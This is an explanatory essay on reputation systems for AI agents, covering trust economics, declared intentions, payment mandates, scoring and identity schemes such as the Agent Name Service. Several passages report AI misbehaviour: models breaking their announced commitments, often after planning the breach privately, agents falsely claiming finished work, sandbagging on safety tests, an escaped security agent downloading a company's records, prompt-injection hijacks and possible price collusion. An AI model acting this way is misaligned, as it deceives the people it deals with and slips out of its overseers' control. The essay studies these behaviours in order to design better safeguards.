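# Reputation systems for AI agents: published intentions, trust evaluations and records that can be checked

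## What reputation does, and what an AI agent would publish

A reputation system collects evidence of how parties behaved in past dealings and shows it to others who are deciding whether to deal with them. Online marketplaces have run such systems for human buyers and sellers since the 1990s. Reputation systems for AI agents apply the idea to agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over several steps, using tools and dealing with other parties. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it. People already delegate a good deal of work to agents. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists booking travel, negotiating contracts, managing financial portfolios and coordinating supply chains. An agent doing such work will eventually meet another agent that neither it nor its operator has dealt with before.

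Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to get a supply agreement translated from Korean, a job worth $500. Several translation agents offer to do it, and all of them ask for payment in advance. The purchasing agent has never used any of them, and nobody at the company reads Korean well enough to check the translation.

The purchasing agent needs a basis for trust, meaning its own expectation that a particular agent will do this particular task as asked. Reputation is what the public record of an agent's past conduct leads others to expect of it. The two can differ. For example, the company may trust a translation agent with an excellent record to translate a product leaflet, but not an indemnity clause. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make nearly the same distinction, treating reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold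 that depends on the context. Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, add that reputation is only one source of trust, and that a party's own past dealings are another. The purchasing agent has no past dealings to go on, so it has to rely mostly on other people's experience.

### Two problems for the buyer

The purchasing agent has no information about which translation agents are good. One may run on a weak model, another may lack legal vocabulary, and their operators have an incentive to hide this. Economists call the danger adverse selection. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad will pay only a price that reflects average quality. Good sellers find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average quality further.

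Even if a company picks a capable agent, the agent can still do careless work once its operator has been paid, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose careful work, with a second pass over every clause, costs the operator $150 in computing and checking, while a raw draft costs $10. Skipping the second pass saves the operator $140, and the company may not find out until a dispute arises over the agreement, or may never find out.

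A record of past conduct can help with both problems. It lets buyers sort good sellers from bad, and the prospect of a bad entry gives each seller a reason to behave well. On eBay the effect on behaviour seems to have mattered more. In May 2008 the company stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings on buyers, which removed a threat of retaliation that had kept many buyers from complaining. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users across the change. Bad sellers did not leave the market any faster, which they should have done if the more honest record had worked mainly by sorting. But buyers' satisfaction rose, as measured by separate anonymous ratings whose rules eBay had not changed, and Klein and colleagues conclude that sellers mostly stayed and improved. Their sample leans towards large professional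 sellers, who had a business to protect and could improve it easily, so the result may not carry over to sellers with less at stake.

### From conduct to record and back

Reputation works as a loop. The purchasing agent hires one of the translation agents, and the buyer, or someone else able to judge the work, publishes an opinion of it. Later, another company's agent looking for the same service reads that opinion and decides whether to place an order. The translation agent's operator sees orders rise or fall, and so has a reason to keep the second pass or restore it. Hu and colleagues describe the same loop in more detail and add explicit rewards and penalties, such as higher prices, better placement in search results or expulsion from a marketplace.

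Hu and colleagues also list the conditions that designers of such systems usually take for granted. The rated party has to persist, so that old ratings bear on new dealings. Observers must be able to trace an outcome to the party that caused it. Past conduct has to predict future conduct at least roughly, and a bad reputation has to hurt the rated party enough to change its behavior or keep it out. Hu and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions, since an operator can swap the model, instructions or memory behind an unchanged name, and can copy or discard the whole agent at almost no expense. They conclude that reputation is the wrong tool for governing such agents. That conclusion may be too quick, because operators are people and firms with income to lose, and ratings could influence an agent's conduct through its operator even if the agent itself is indifferent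 to them.

### The donation game

How much do others need to know about past conduct before good conduct pays? The standard model is the donation game. A player can pay a cost *c* to give another player a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. When two players each decide whether to help the other, the payoffs with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 are these:

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
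|---|---|---|
| **You help** | you get 4 (*b* − *c*) | you get −1 (−*c*) |
| **You refuse** | you get 5 (*b*) | you get 0 |

Refusing leaves you better off by 1, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players therefore both refuse and get nothing, although each could have had 4. If the same two meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's refusal, and helping can become worthwhile. But the purchasing agent and the translation agent may never meet again. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) studies the alternative, in which a player who helps later gets help from somebody else who knows about the earlier act.

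They had worked out the condition for this some years before. In the simplified model that Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, solve exactly, every player carries a mark, good or bad, depending on whether that player helped or refused when last in a position to help. Defectors never help. Discriminators help players with a good mark and refuse those with a bad one. A discriminator knows the other's mark only with probability *q*, and otherwise assumes that it is good. Cooperation can then be stable only if

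*q* > *c* / *b*.

An agent that refuses to help saves *c* now. When it later needs help, a discriminator will withhold *b* if it knows about the refusal, which happens with probability *q*, so the expected loss is *q* times *b*. Refusing leaves the agent worse off only if that loss exceeds *c*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, *q* must exceed 0.2.

Hu and colleagues restate this as an "if and only if". The original derivation is weaker than that: the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Players also need enough of a future. In each round of the model a player is either a possible helper or a possible recipient, with equal chances, and the average number of rounds has to exceed (*bq* + *c*) / (*bq* − *c*). For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 that gives:

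| Chance of knowing the record (*q*) | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | no number is enough |
| 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

Just above the threshold, reputation works only among parties who expect to stay in business for a long time. Everyone in the model starts with a good mark, so a defector receives free help until its first refusal becomes known. The punishment then takes time to outweigh that gain. A bad mark does little harm to a seller who is about to close. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu which found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their average over their time on the site.

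In the model, defectors also win if discriminators are too rare at the start, even when *q* is high, because hardly anyone acts on what the marks show. A registry of agents would have the same problem if few buyers consulted it.

Group size also matters. In a simulation where about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperative strategies averaged 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Ten witnesses are a smaller share of a larger group, so *q* falls as the group grows, and a public record is one way to keep it high.

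The marks are crude. A discriminator who refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad mark as if it had cheated an honest partner. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points to the same flaw. Its simulated agents always refused partners with a bad mark and had to learn how to treat partners with a good one. They moved from refusing everyone to helping partners with a good mark, but the marks still did not distinguish punishment from exploitation. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund report that only eight rules of the types they consider both sustain cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies, and none of the eight penalises a justified refusal. But to know whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know about the other party's past, and perhaps about the past of that party's partners. For AI agents, this suggests that a bare count of completed and declined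 jobs could penalise a translation agent for turning away a fraudulent client.

The same kind of calculation applies to the $500 contract, although buyer and seller have different roles and the players in the donation game do not. Careful work earns the operator $350, and cutting corners saves $140. If a bad entry can lose the operator only the next contract, honesty is more profitable when the probability that the next buyer knows of the entry is above 140/350, or 0.4. If the entry stays visible to the next five buyers and can lose the operator a contract with each, a probability of just over 0.08 per buyer is enough. How long a bad entry lasts can therefore matter as much as how many people see it.

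### Where the idea comes from

Helping strangers learn each other's records takes work, and somebody has to pay for it. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that medieval merchants solved this problem with private judges. In their model, which they base partly on the fairs of Champagne, a trader asks a judge about a prospective partner before dealing, can bring a complaint afterwards, and risks a boycott for ignoring the judgment. The judges supply the information that reputation depends on, so they need no police. The theory is sound, but Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, went back to the evidence and found that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs, with officials who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The fairs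 are therefore poor evidence that reputation can replace enforcement. eBay launched an online reputation system in February 1996, a few months after its first auction, and at first let any user rate any other, even if they had never traded. Computer scientists have built trust models for software agents since the late 1990s, including the Beta Reputation System of 2002, which Klos and La Poutré extended to networks with no central store of ratings. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, built on an earlier design for a marketplace of AI services. By 2025 developers had proposed ERC-8004, a standard for open agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain.

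### Two kinds of published record

Most of these systems record only what others thought of a party afterwards. The proposal for AI agents adds declared intentions, which are statements published before an agent acts of what it will or will not do. The translation agent might declare that it will deliver within 24 hours, send the text to no other service and flag every clause it is unsure of. This fixes in advance what would count as cheating. If the company later learns that its agreement went to an outside service, it can point to a broken commitment, whereas without the declaration the two sides might argue over what they had understood. But the declaration alone proves very little, since a dishonest operator can publish the same words just as easily.

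A trust evaluation is a judgement that one party, the rater, publishes about another agent's conduct, with or without evidence. The rater can be a person or an agent. After the job, the purchasing agent might publish that the translation arrived on time, that a lawyer found two clauses wrong, and that neither had been flagged. This evaluation is directly relevant to the declaration and would be more useful to the next buyer than four stars out of five. Kolonin and colleagues distinguish endorsements, which one member of a network grants to another and can later withdraw, from ratings, which are attached to a particular transaction or other event.

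Both kinds of record do more good if they are portable, meaning that they keep their meaning and can be checked outside the platform where they were made. Suppose that a translation agent finds its customers on five marketplaces of equal size, and that each keeps its ratings to itself. At most a fifth of the agent's future buyers can then see a botched job on one marketplace. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, a 0.2 chance of knowing the agent's record is too low to sustain cooperation. An agent that cheated everywhere would still get bad ratings on all five marketplaces, so separate records mostly protect sellers that cheat occasionally or that move to another marketplace after cheating.

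A record or score is auditable if an outsider can trace it to its evidence and recompute it. Portable records and scores are not always auditable. For example, a marketplace could sign a translation agent's score of 4.9 but keep the individual ratings secret. A purchasing agent anywhere could then confirm that the marketplace issued the score, but could not tell whether it came from four hundred legal translations or from a dozen product leaflets ordered by friends of the translation agent's operator.

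## Declaring intentions in a form that others can check

A declared intention adds to an agent's record only if somebody can later tell whether the agent kept it. "We deliver within 24 hours" is much easier to check than "We deliver excellent translations", a promise that hardly any translation would clearly break. Existing kinds of declaration also differ a good deal in whether the operator loses anything by breaking its word.

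### From a list of skills to a deposit

The weakest declaration is a description of what an agent can do. A2A, a protocol that agents use to delegate work to each other, provides this description in a standard file called the Agent Card, which other programs can read at a fixed web address. Google released A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the required fields, which include a name, a version, network addresses, supported technical features and a set of skills. An agent's model, memory, tools and plans stay hidden from other agents.

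Some of this is easy to check. If a card does not offer push notifications, for example, the agent must return a specific error to any request for them. The skills are harder to check because each is just a name, a description and some tags. A2A has no test for "legal translation", so any agent can list it. An operator can sign its card, which lets a client detect a copy in which an attacker has changed the address. But as Ghumare points out, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signature.

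Some AI developers also publish rules of behaviour for their models, such as a rule that a model should not deceive the people it works for. A buyer can learn more about conduct from these rules than from a list of skills. However, the rules apply to a model in general, and the translation agent's operator adds its own instructions and tools. The rules also describe the developer's aims, which the model may not always meet, and a buyer usually has no claim against the developer when it doesn't.

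A signed mandate is more specific. It records what a user has authorised an agent to do, so it limits the buyer's agent rather than the seller's. Google's payment protocol, AP2, handles purchases that no human is watching roughly as follows. The purchasing agent drafts a set of limits, such as one Korean translation for at most $500. A manager reads them on a screen that no language model controls, and signs. This "open" mandate contains the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds an offer, the seller signs the exact order. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for that order and sends the seller both mandates. The seller's software checks the signatures, tests the order against each limit that applies to it, and returns a signed receipt whether it accepts or refuses. A parallel mandate covers the payment. All these checks must run in ordinary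 deterministic code, because the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what the manager authorised and what the seller agreed to supply, but they don't show whether the translation was accurate. AP2 leaves the contents of the seller's signed order open, so a seller could in principle include a deadline or a promise to check every clause twice.

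Much of this is still being developed. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would base standards for agent payments on AP2 and a related Mastercard framework. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised. In September, FIDO's chief executive described verifiable limits and revocation as work still to be done in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

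An agent can also announce a plan for a particular job. The translation agent might tell the company that it will finish a draft by noon, revise it in the afternoon and keep the text on its own servers. Such a plan is closer to what a buyer wants to know than any general rule, but nothing yet obliges the agent to follow it.

A deposit can give the operator a financial reason to keep the agent's word. A neutral third party holds the operator's money and pays it to the company if the agent breaks its word. Skipping the second pass saves the operator $140. If the company discovers only one in four skipped passes, the deposit must exceed $560, more than the price of the job, before skipping loses the operator money on average. If a better check catches half of them, the threshold falls to $280. So a deposit works best where checking is already fairly good. Somebody also has to decide whether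 the agent broke its word, and a buyer who collects the deposit has a reason to complain falsely. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the contract pair each performance requirement with a way to verify it and an automatic penalty. They would also protect the agent that does the work, with compensation if the client cancels and terms for renegotiation if circumstances change.

Readable code can make a commitment without any deposit. For example, two simple programs might play the donation game, in which a player who helps loses 1 and the other player gains 5. Each program can read the other's code first, and helps only if the two are identical. Both therefore help, and each gets 4. If one operator substitutes a different program, the other program refuses to help it, and the substitute gets 0 at best. Neither operator gains by changing their own program. Game theorists call this a program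 equilibrium.

Agents built on language models are much harder to read. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it will skip the second pass, and a buyer would also need proof of which configuration is running. Operators can still put parts of a commitment into ordinary code. A short program can hold the $500 and release it only if a file arrives before the deadline, although it cannot check whether the translation is good.

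### What a checkable declaration contains

The translation agent's promise to the company could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | The agent's identifier, with its operator's signature |
| What | Translate the agreement into English, flag every doubtful clause, send the text to no outside service |
| Under which conditions | The client supplies a legible file of at most 40 pages |
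| By when | Within 24 hours of receiving the file |
| Tested how | Delivery time from the receiving server; a bilingual lawyer reviews ten clauses chosen at random |
| With what remedy | Full refund if late; $50 for each wrong clause that the agent did not flag |

The test is usually the hardest field to fill in. For mandates, AP2 requires anyone who adds a new type of limit to also define how to evaluate it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split the task into smaller pieces until it can. That suits software, where a program can run tests. Translation is harder to check. The lawyer reads ten clauses as a compromise between reading everything and reading nothing. The promise to use no outside service is even harder to check, because the finished translation wouldn't show whether it had been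 broken.

The conditions matter too, because without them an honest agent could fail through no fault of its own, for example if a blurred scan takes two days to decipher. Some promises are impossible to keep from the start. If the translation agent keeps no memory between sessions, it cannot keep a promise to send the company corrections next month. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises and distinguishes them from feasible promises that an agent breaks. An operator could prevent many impossible promises by checking each declaration against its agent's tools and memory.

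### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In the worst case, called a babbling equilibrium, messages have no connection with the facts and receivers sensibly ignore them. A declaration such as "We make a second pass over every clause" could become uninformative in this way, because both careful and careless operators will write it.

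But a costless statement can still be informative if the sender has no reason to mislead. Suppose the translation agent handles contracts well and medical records badly, and its operator must refund every bad job. The operator would lose money on medical work, so a buyer can believe a notice that the agent takes only contracts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the standard result that costless messages can be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned. It adds that a history of reliable behaviour, reputation and repeated dealings can also make such messages credible.

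Human buyers may give less weight to an agent's stated intentions than to a person's. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) cites earlier research in which people judged humans mainly by their intentions but artificial agents by their actions. If that holds for commercial agents, a good explanation for a late delivery will do little for an agent's reputation, and its stated intentions will matter mostly as a standard for judging its actions.

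### Scoring declarations afterwards

Agents can declare their intentions as probabilities, which others can score once the outcomes are known. Suppose an agent declares a 95% chance of on-time delivery for each of 40 jobs and delivers 30 on time. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the declared probability and the outcome, counted here as 1 for on time and 0 for late. Each on-time job contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, and each late job contributes 0.95², or 0.9025, so the average over the 40 jobs is 0.2275. Lower scores are better. If the agent had declared 75%, its actual on-time rate, it would have scored 0.1875.

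No other declaration would have done better than 75%. If the agent makes the same declaration for every job, its mean score is

(declared rate − actual rate)² + actual rate × (1 − actual rate).

Only the first term depends on what the agent declared, and it is zero when the declaration matches the outcome. The penalty for the exaggeration here is 0.2², or 0.04.

The second term rewards predictability, which buyers should not confuse with quality. An agent that declares a 10% on-time rate and delivers one job in ten on time scores 0.09. That is better than either version of the agent above, but the agent is nearly useless to anyone with a deadline. A registry should therefore show the actual on-time rate next to the score.

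Buyers also need scores from a fair number of jobs to judge an agent. An agent with a true on-time rate of 95% will be late at least once in four jobs about 19% of the time, so a buyer can learn little from one early failure. If the jobs were independent, the chance of such an agent being late on ten or more of 40 jobs would be only about 1 in 50,000. Even then, the score influences the agent's operator only if buyers look at it. If most buyers choose whichever agent declares the highest number, the benefit of declaring 95% may well outweigh a penalty of 0.04. The delivery times also have to come from someone other than the agent.

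### Do language-model agents do what they announce?

Earlier experiments, including one by Taylor and Bergen in 2025, found that language models misstate what they intend to do when doing so helps them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models depart from their public announcements. They gave nine models the rules of six well-known games, told each model what it and the other players had announced, and asked for its real choice.

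In one of these games, the Diner's Dilemma, diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth $5 to the person eating it and costs $2, and an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one of them switches to the expensive dish, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others only $1.80. Every diner has the same incentive to switch, but if all five do, each comes out only $2 ahead.

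Models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases across the six games and groups of three to five players. The rate was lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, at 29.4%, and highest for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at 68.2%.

I would not read 56.6% as a rate of cheating.

The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them, and the prompt told the models to maximise their own outcome. Some broken announcements helped the group. In a fishing game, for example, models often caught fewer fish than announced, which kept the fish stock in a shared lake from collapsing. Models broke their word 38.4% of the time when they could profit from it at the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group. Shi and colleagues had another model rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. Most of it showed little or no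 sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its word, so a monitor that searches for openly deceptive reasoning would miss most cases.

A follow-up experiment let the models write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents in a group for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

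| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. The spread suggests that an agent's record of keeping promises in one kind of work may be a poor guide to whether it will keep them in another.

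Where models broke their announcements most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaches in private. However, the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would tell the others, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

A buyer who only counted broken promises would have misjudged these agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke its announcements 98.4% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2, but it did this by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Llama agents earned an average of 2.99 each, close to the best result the group could share, while GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00.

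Seeing the results changed some models' behaviour. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke between 90% and 100% in every round. When the researchers mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 in one group, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but each still earned 2.00 a round. A reputation system that scored agents only on keeping their promises would have rewarded them for honestly announcing a choice that left everyone worse off.

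Llama did badly among other models because it tended to act on their announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, against 2.62 for each Claude agent. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 against their 2.37. Its losses grew when it announced last, after reading all the other announcements. Agents from different developers evidently cannot assume that an announcement means the same thing to everyone. A declaration format could help by stating whether a promise is binding.

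Shi and colleagues warn against using their percentages as estimates for deployed systems. The games had no customers, contracts or lasting records, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Still, similar gaps have appeared in more ordinary work. *Empty Commitments* cites 2026 studies in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and then broke it, falsely claimed to have finished work, and wrote reports that differed from their activity logs. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on capability and safety tests, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

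### What a public plan gives away

Publishing intentions can put an agent at a disadvantage even when every declaration is honest. If the company's purchasing agent publishes that it will pay up to $600 and needs the translation by Friday, sellers have little reason to quote $500. A translation agent that publishes its next bid lets a competitor bid a dollar less.

AP2 limits the harm from disclosure by having the purchasing agent reveal only the limits that the seller needs to check the order, and only after the seller has signed a price. The seller may still use the buyer's price ceiling in later deals. Alternatively, an operator can publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the text if the operator adds random characters before hashing. The operator reveals the plan after the job, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. The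 operator therefore can't change the plan unnoticed, but buyers can't compare plans before choosing an agent.

Public plans can also help sellers collude. In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed their fares by computer. An airline could post a fare increase that would take effect weeks later, wait to see whether its rivals posted the same increase, and withdraw its own if they did not. The department alleged that the airlines used these notices to negotiate higher fares and to trade an increase on one route for one on another. The last of the airlines settled in 1994 without a trial, and the settlement largely stopped them from announcing fare increases before the new fares went on sale.

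The notices were not binding, since an airline could withdraw an increase before selling any tickets at the new price. They were still informative because the airlines had a common interest in higher fares, at their passengers' expense. AI agents could exchange such signals in seconds. If they could read each other's code, they could also make the agreement binding. A rule such as "charge $500 as long as every other translation agent does" has the same structure as the rule that sustained cooperation in the donation game. A registry could reduce the risk of collusion by accepting declarations about conduct and delivery while leaving future prices to private quotes. Translation agents could still divide up the market by declaring which clients they will turn away.

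## Attaching a record to an agent: keys, versions and owners

The translation agent's declaration began with an identifier, and buyers will file their ratings under it. Suppose that after 400 good jobs the operator replaces the agent's model with one that costs a tenth as much to run. The identifier, the web address and the 400 ratings stay the same. The ratings' usefulness to a buyer now depends on what the identifier refers to.

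Many agents and services have no verifiable name. Sharif's *Agent Identity Framework* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to AI models, and 99.4% of them had no cryptographic way to verify identity. On 30 October 2026 an intruder downloaded many records from a sales tool that WorkOS, a maker of login software, used internally. The intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, WorkOS learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read its first notice and came forward. An identifier would have helped WorkOS only if its sales tool had refused agents without one.

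### What the name refers to

| The name refers to | What can change behind it | Who loses from a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic key | Model, instructions, tools, memory, and the operator too if somebody sells or steals the key | Whoever holds the key, until they make a new one |
| A web domain | All of the above, since domains can also change hands | The domain's current owner |
| A model version | Instructions, tools, memory and operator | The model's developer, and every operator that uses the model, careful or not |
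| A whole configuration | The operator, and whatever material the agent receives | Hardly anyone, if a small edit is enough to get a new name |
| An operator | Everything about the agent | The operator, across all its agents |

A record should help predict what the agent will do next, and a bad record should hurt someone who can improve the agent. Attaching the record to the configuration (the model, instructions, tools and memory together) is best for prediction, because the configuration determines how the agent behaves. But a configuration has no income to lose, while the operator does. The drawback of attaching the record to the operator is that one operator may run an excellent translation agent and a terrible booking agent, so a single record would be a poor guide to either.

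A registry can list several of these things together. *AICID* (2026), a proposed identifier for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, gives each system a permanent number and records its base model, the model's version and the human operator. Sharif also distinguishes the implementation from each running copy, so that two simultaneous copies have different identities. A buyer could then look up the configuration to predict quality and the operator to see who would be responsible for a failure.

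### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service builds on web domains. It originated at GoDaddy, which sells domains, and became a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software, on 10 November 2026. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) lists eleven supporting organisations. The published specifications are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, and CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography in the reference code.

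Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out the process in a draft from April. If the translation agent's operator controls the domain translate.example.com, it runs roughly like this:

1. The operator sends a registration authority the domain, a version number such as 1.0.0, at least one network address and a request for an identity certificate. The operator keeps its private keys.
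2. The authority gives the operator a value to place in the domain's public records or on its web server. Only somebody who controls the domain can do this.
3. The authority obtains two certificates. The server certificate is the kind that websites use, and it covers the domain. The identity certificate ties a key to the full name, ans://v1.0.0.translate.example.com. The operator can also bring its own server certificate.
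4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public list in which later changes are detectable. The operator then publishes domain records that point to the entry.
5. The purchasing agent connects and checks the server certificate, as a browser would. For a larger job it can also compare the certificate's fingerprint with one in the domain records, and with one in the log.

The translation agent can ask for the purchasing agent's identity certificate in return to find out which registered version of its client it is dealing with.

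After these checks, the company knows that it has reached whoever controls the domain, and that the operator declared a particular version on a particular date. It doesn't yet know whether the domain is the right one, because a fraudster who owns a look-alike domain can pass the same checks. The company therefore needs the correct address from another source, or evidence of the organisation behind the domain. ANS has an optional field for a legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies and other organisations.

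When an operator changes an agent, the operator must register a new version and get a new identity certificate. The domain and server certificate stay the same. Courtney and colleagues suggest that rating services attach the record to the domain, so that it carries over from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, and each log entry links back to the version it replaces. Both versions remain active until the operator retires the old one. Since they share a server certificate, a buyer can't tell from that certificate which version answered.

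### Silent replacement

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. Without the company noticing, one of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it towards recommending the supplier's own products.

Under the April draft of ANS, operators must register every change, but the monitoring service compares only domain records and published descriptions with the registered ones. An operator that swapped the model without registering the change would pass every check. The draft therefore doesn't support the claim by Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Courtney and colleagues list proof of what is running as future work.

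The draft does more to handle changes of ownership. The authority repeats the domain check at each renewal and each new version, while monitors watch the name of the domain's registered holder. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. But if a supplier bought the whole company that holds the domain, the holder's name might never change. DNSid, a rival proposal from the domain company Identity Digital, is meant to keep the responsible party traceable even when a key or domain changes hands, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*.

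### Decentralised identifiers and IDs for single sessions

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a string that leads to a small document listing its controller's public keys. In many versions of the scheme, the controller can replace a key without changing the identifier, so a record can stay attached to the identifier even if a key is stolen. Some DIDs are based on a web domain and others on a blockchain address. Courtney and colleagues mention both kinds as possible additions to ANS.

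A DID shows who controls the identifier but not what the controller is running, and the controller can hand the keys to somebody else. Some kinds of DID are also free to create, which makes it easy for one party to pose as many in a Sybil attack.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much finer-grained ID, one for each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Part of the ID is shared by every instance of the same system and part is unique to the instance. The ID can also link to safety documentation and past incidents. Having an ID for each session lets an investigator tell apart sessions with the same agent, which can behave very differently. For example, hidden instructions in a client's document might hijack the translation agent in one session without affecting the others.

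Chan and colleagues also suggest when a new ID is due:

| What happens | What the ID does |
|---|---|
| The underlying model changes | The system part changes |
| A user fine-tunes the system, training it further on new data | The system part changes and links to the original |
| A user reloads a saved session | The ID stays the same, since old incidents may still matter |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both conversations | Each branch gets its own ID, linked to the common ancestor |

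A user can avoid the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Users can also lend an ID to somebody else, although they may hesitate because the borrower could ruin its reputation. Most sessions are too short to produce much of a record, so a buyer would have to rely mainly on the system's history and look at the instance's own history only for agents that run for weeks or months.

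### Tying the record to a configuration

Configuration binding is meant to reveal when an operator changes part of an agent without telling anyone. The operator computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each component, including the model's weights, the instructions, the tool definitions and the stored memory. It publishes the list of hashes, and raters attach their evaluations to that list. If the operator later changes even one word of the instructions, their hash will no longer match the published one.

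The list shows only what the operator says it is running. For better evidence, the agent can run in a protected area of a processor. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The purchasing agent compares the signed measurement with the published list before it sends the document. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for hardware-backed evidence about AI agents as they run, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

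Sharif distinguishes attestation, a signed claim that is only as reliable as whoever makes it, from evidence, which anyone can check without trusting its source. A file's hash is evidence of what the file contains. The processor's signature is partly a claim, because the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

Many operators could not hash everything. An operator that rents a model over the internet never sees the weights, so it can record only the model's name and must rely on the developer to change that name whenever the model changes. Published documentation can also fall behind the model. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original safety document. Tools on other companies' servers may change without notice, and if an agent keeps a memory of its clients, that memory changes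 after every job.

### How large a change should restart the record?

A hash cannot measure the size of a change. A corrected comma and a new model both produce a completely different fingerprint.

Restarting the record at every change would be simple, but it would punish operators for fixing faults. The translation agent's operator might put off a security update to protect the agent's 400 ratings, or install the update without declaring it. Bad agents could also clear their records by making a trivial change.

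A registry could instead carry over part of the record. Suppose the old version delivered 388 of its 400 jobs on time, and the new version is late on five of its first ten.

| Treatment of the old record | On-time rate shown to buyers |
|---|---|
| Count it in full | 95.9% |
| Count each old job as a tenth of a job | 87.6% |
| Discard it | 50% |

The problem barely shows in the full record, and ten jobs are too few to support a figure of 50%. The right weight presumably depends on which component changed. An agent should lose more of its good record for a new model than for a new greeting, but a single line of instructions can also change behaviour completely, for example "skip the second pass unless the client is a law firm".

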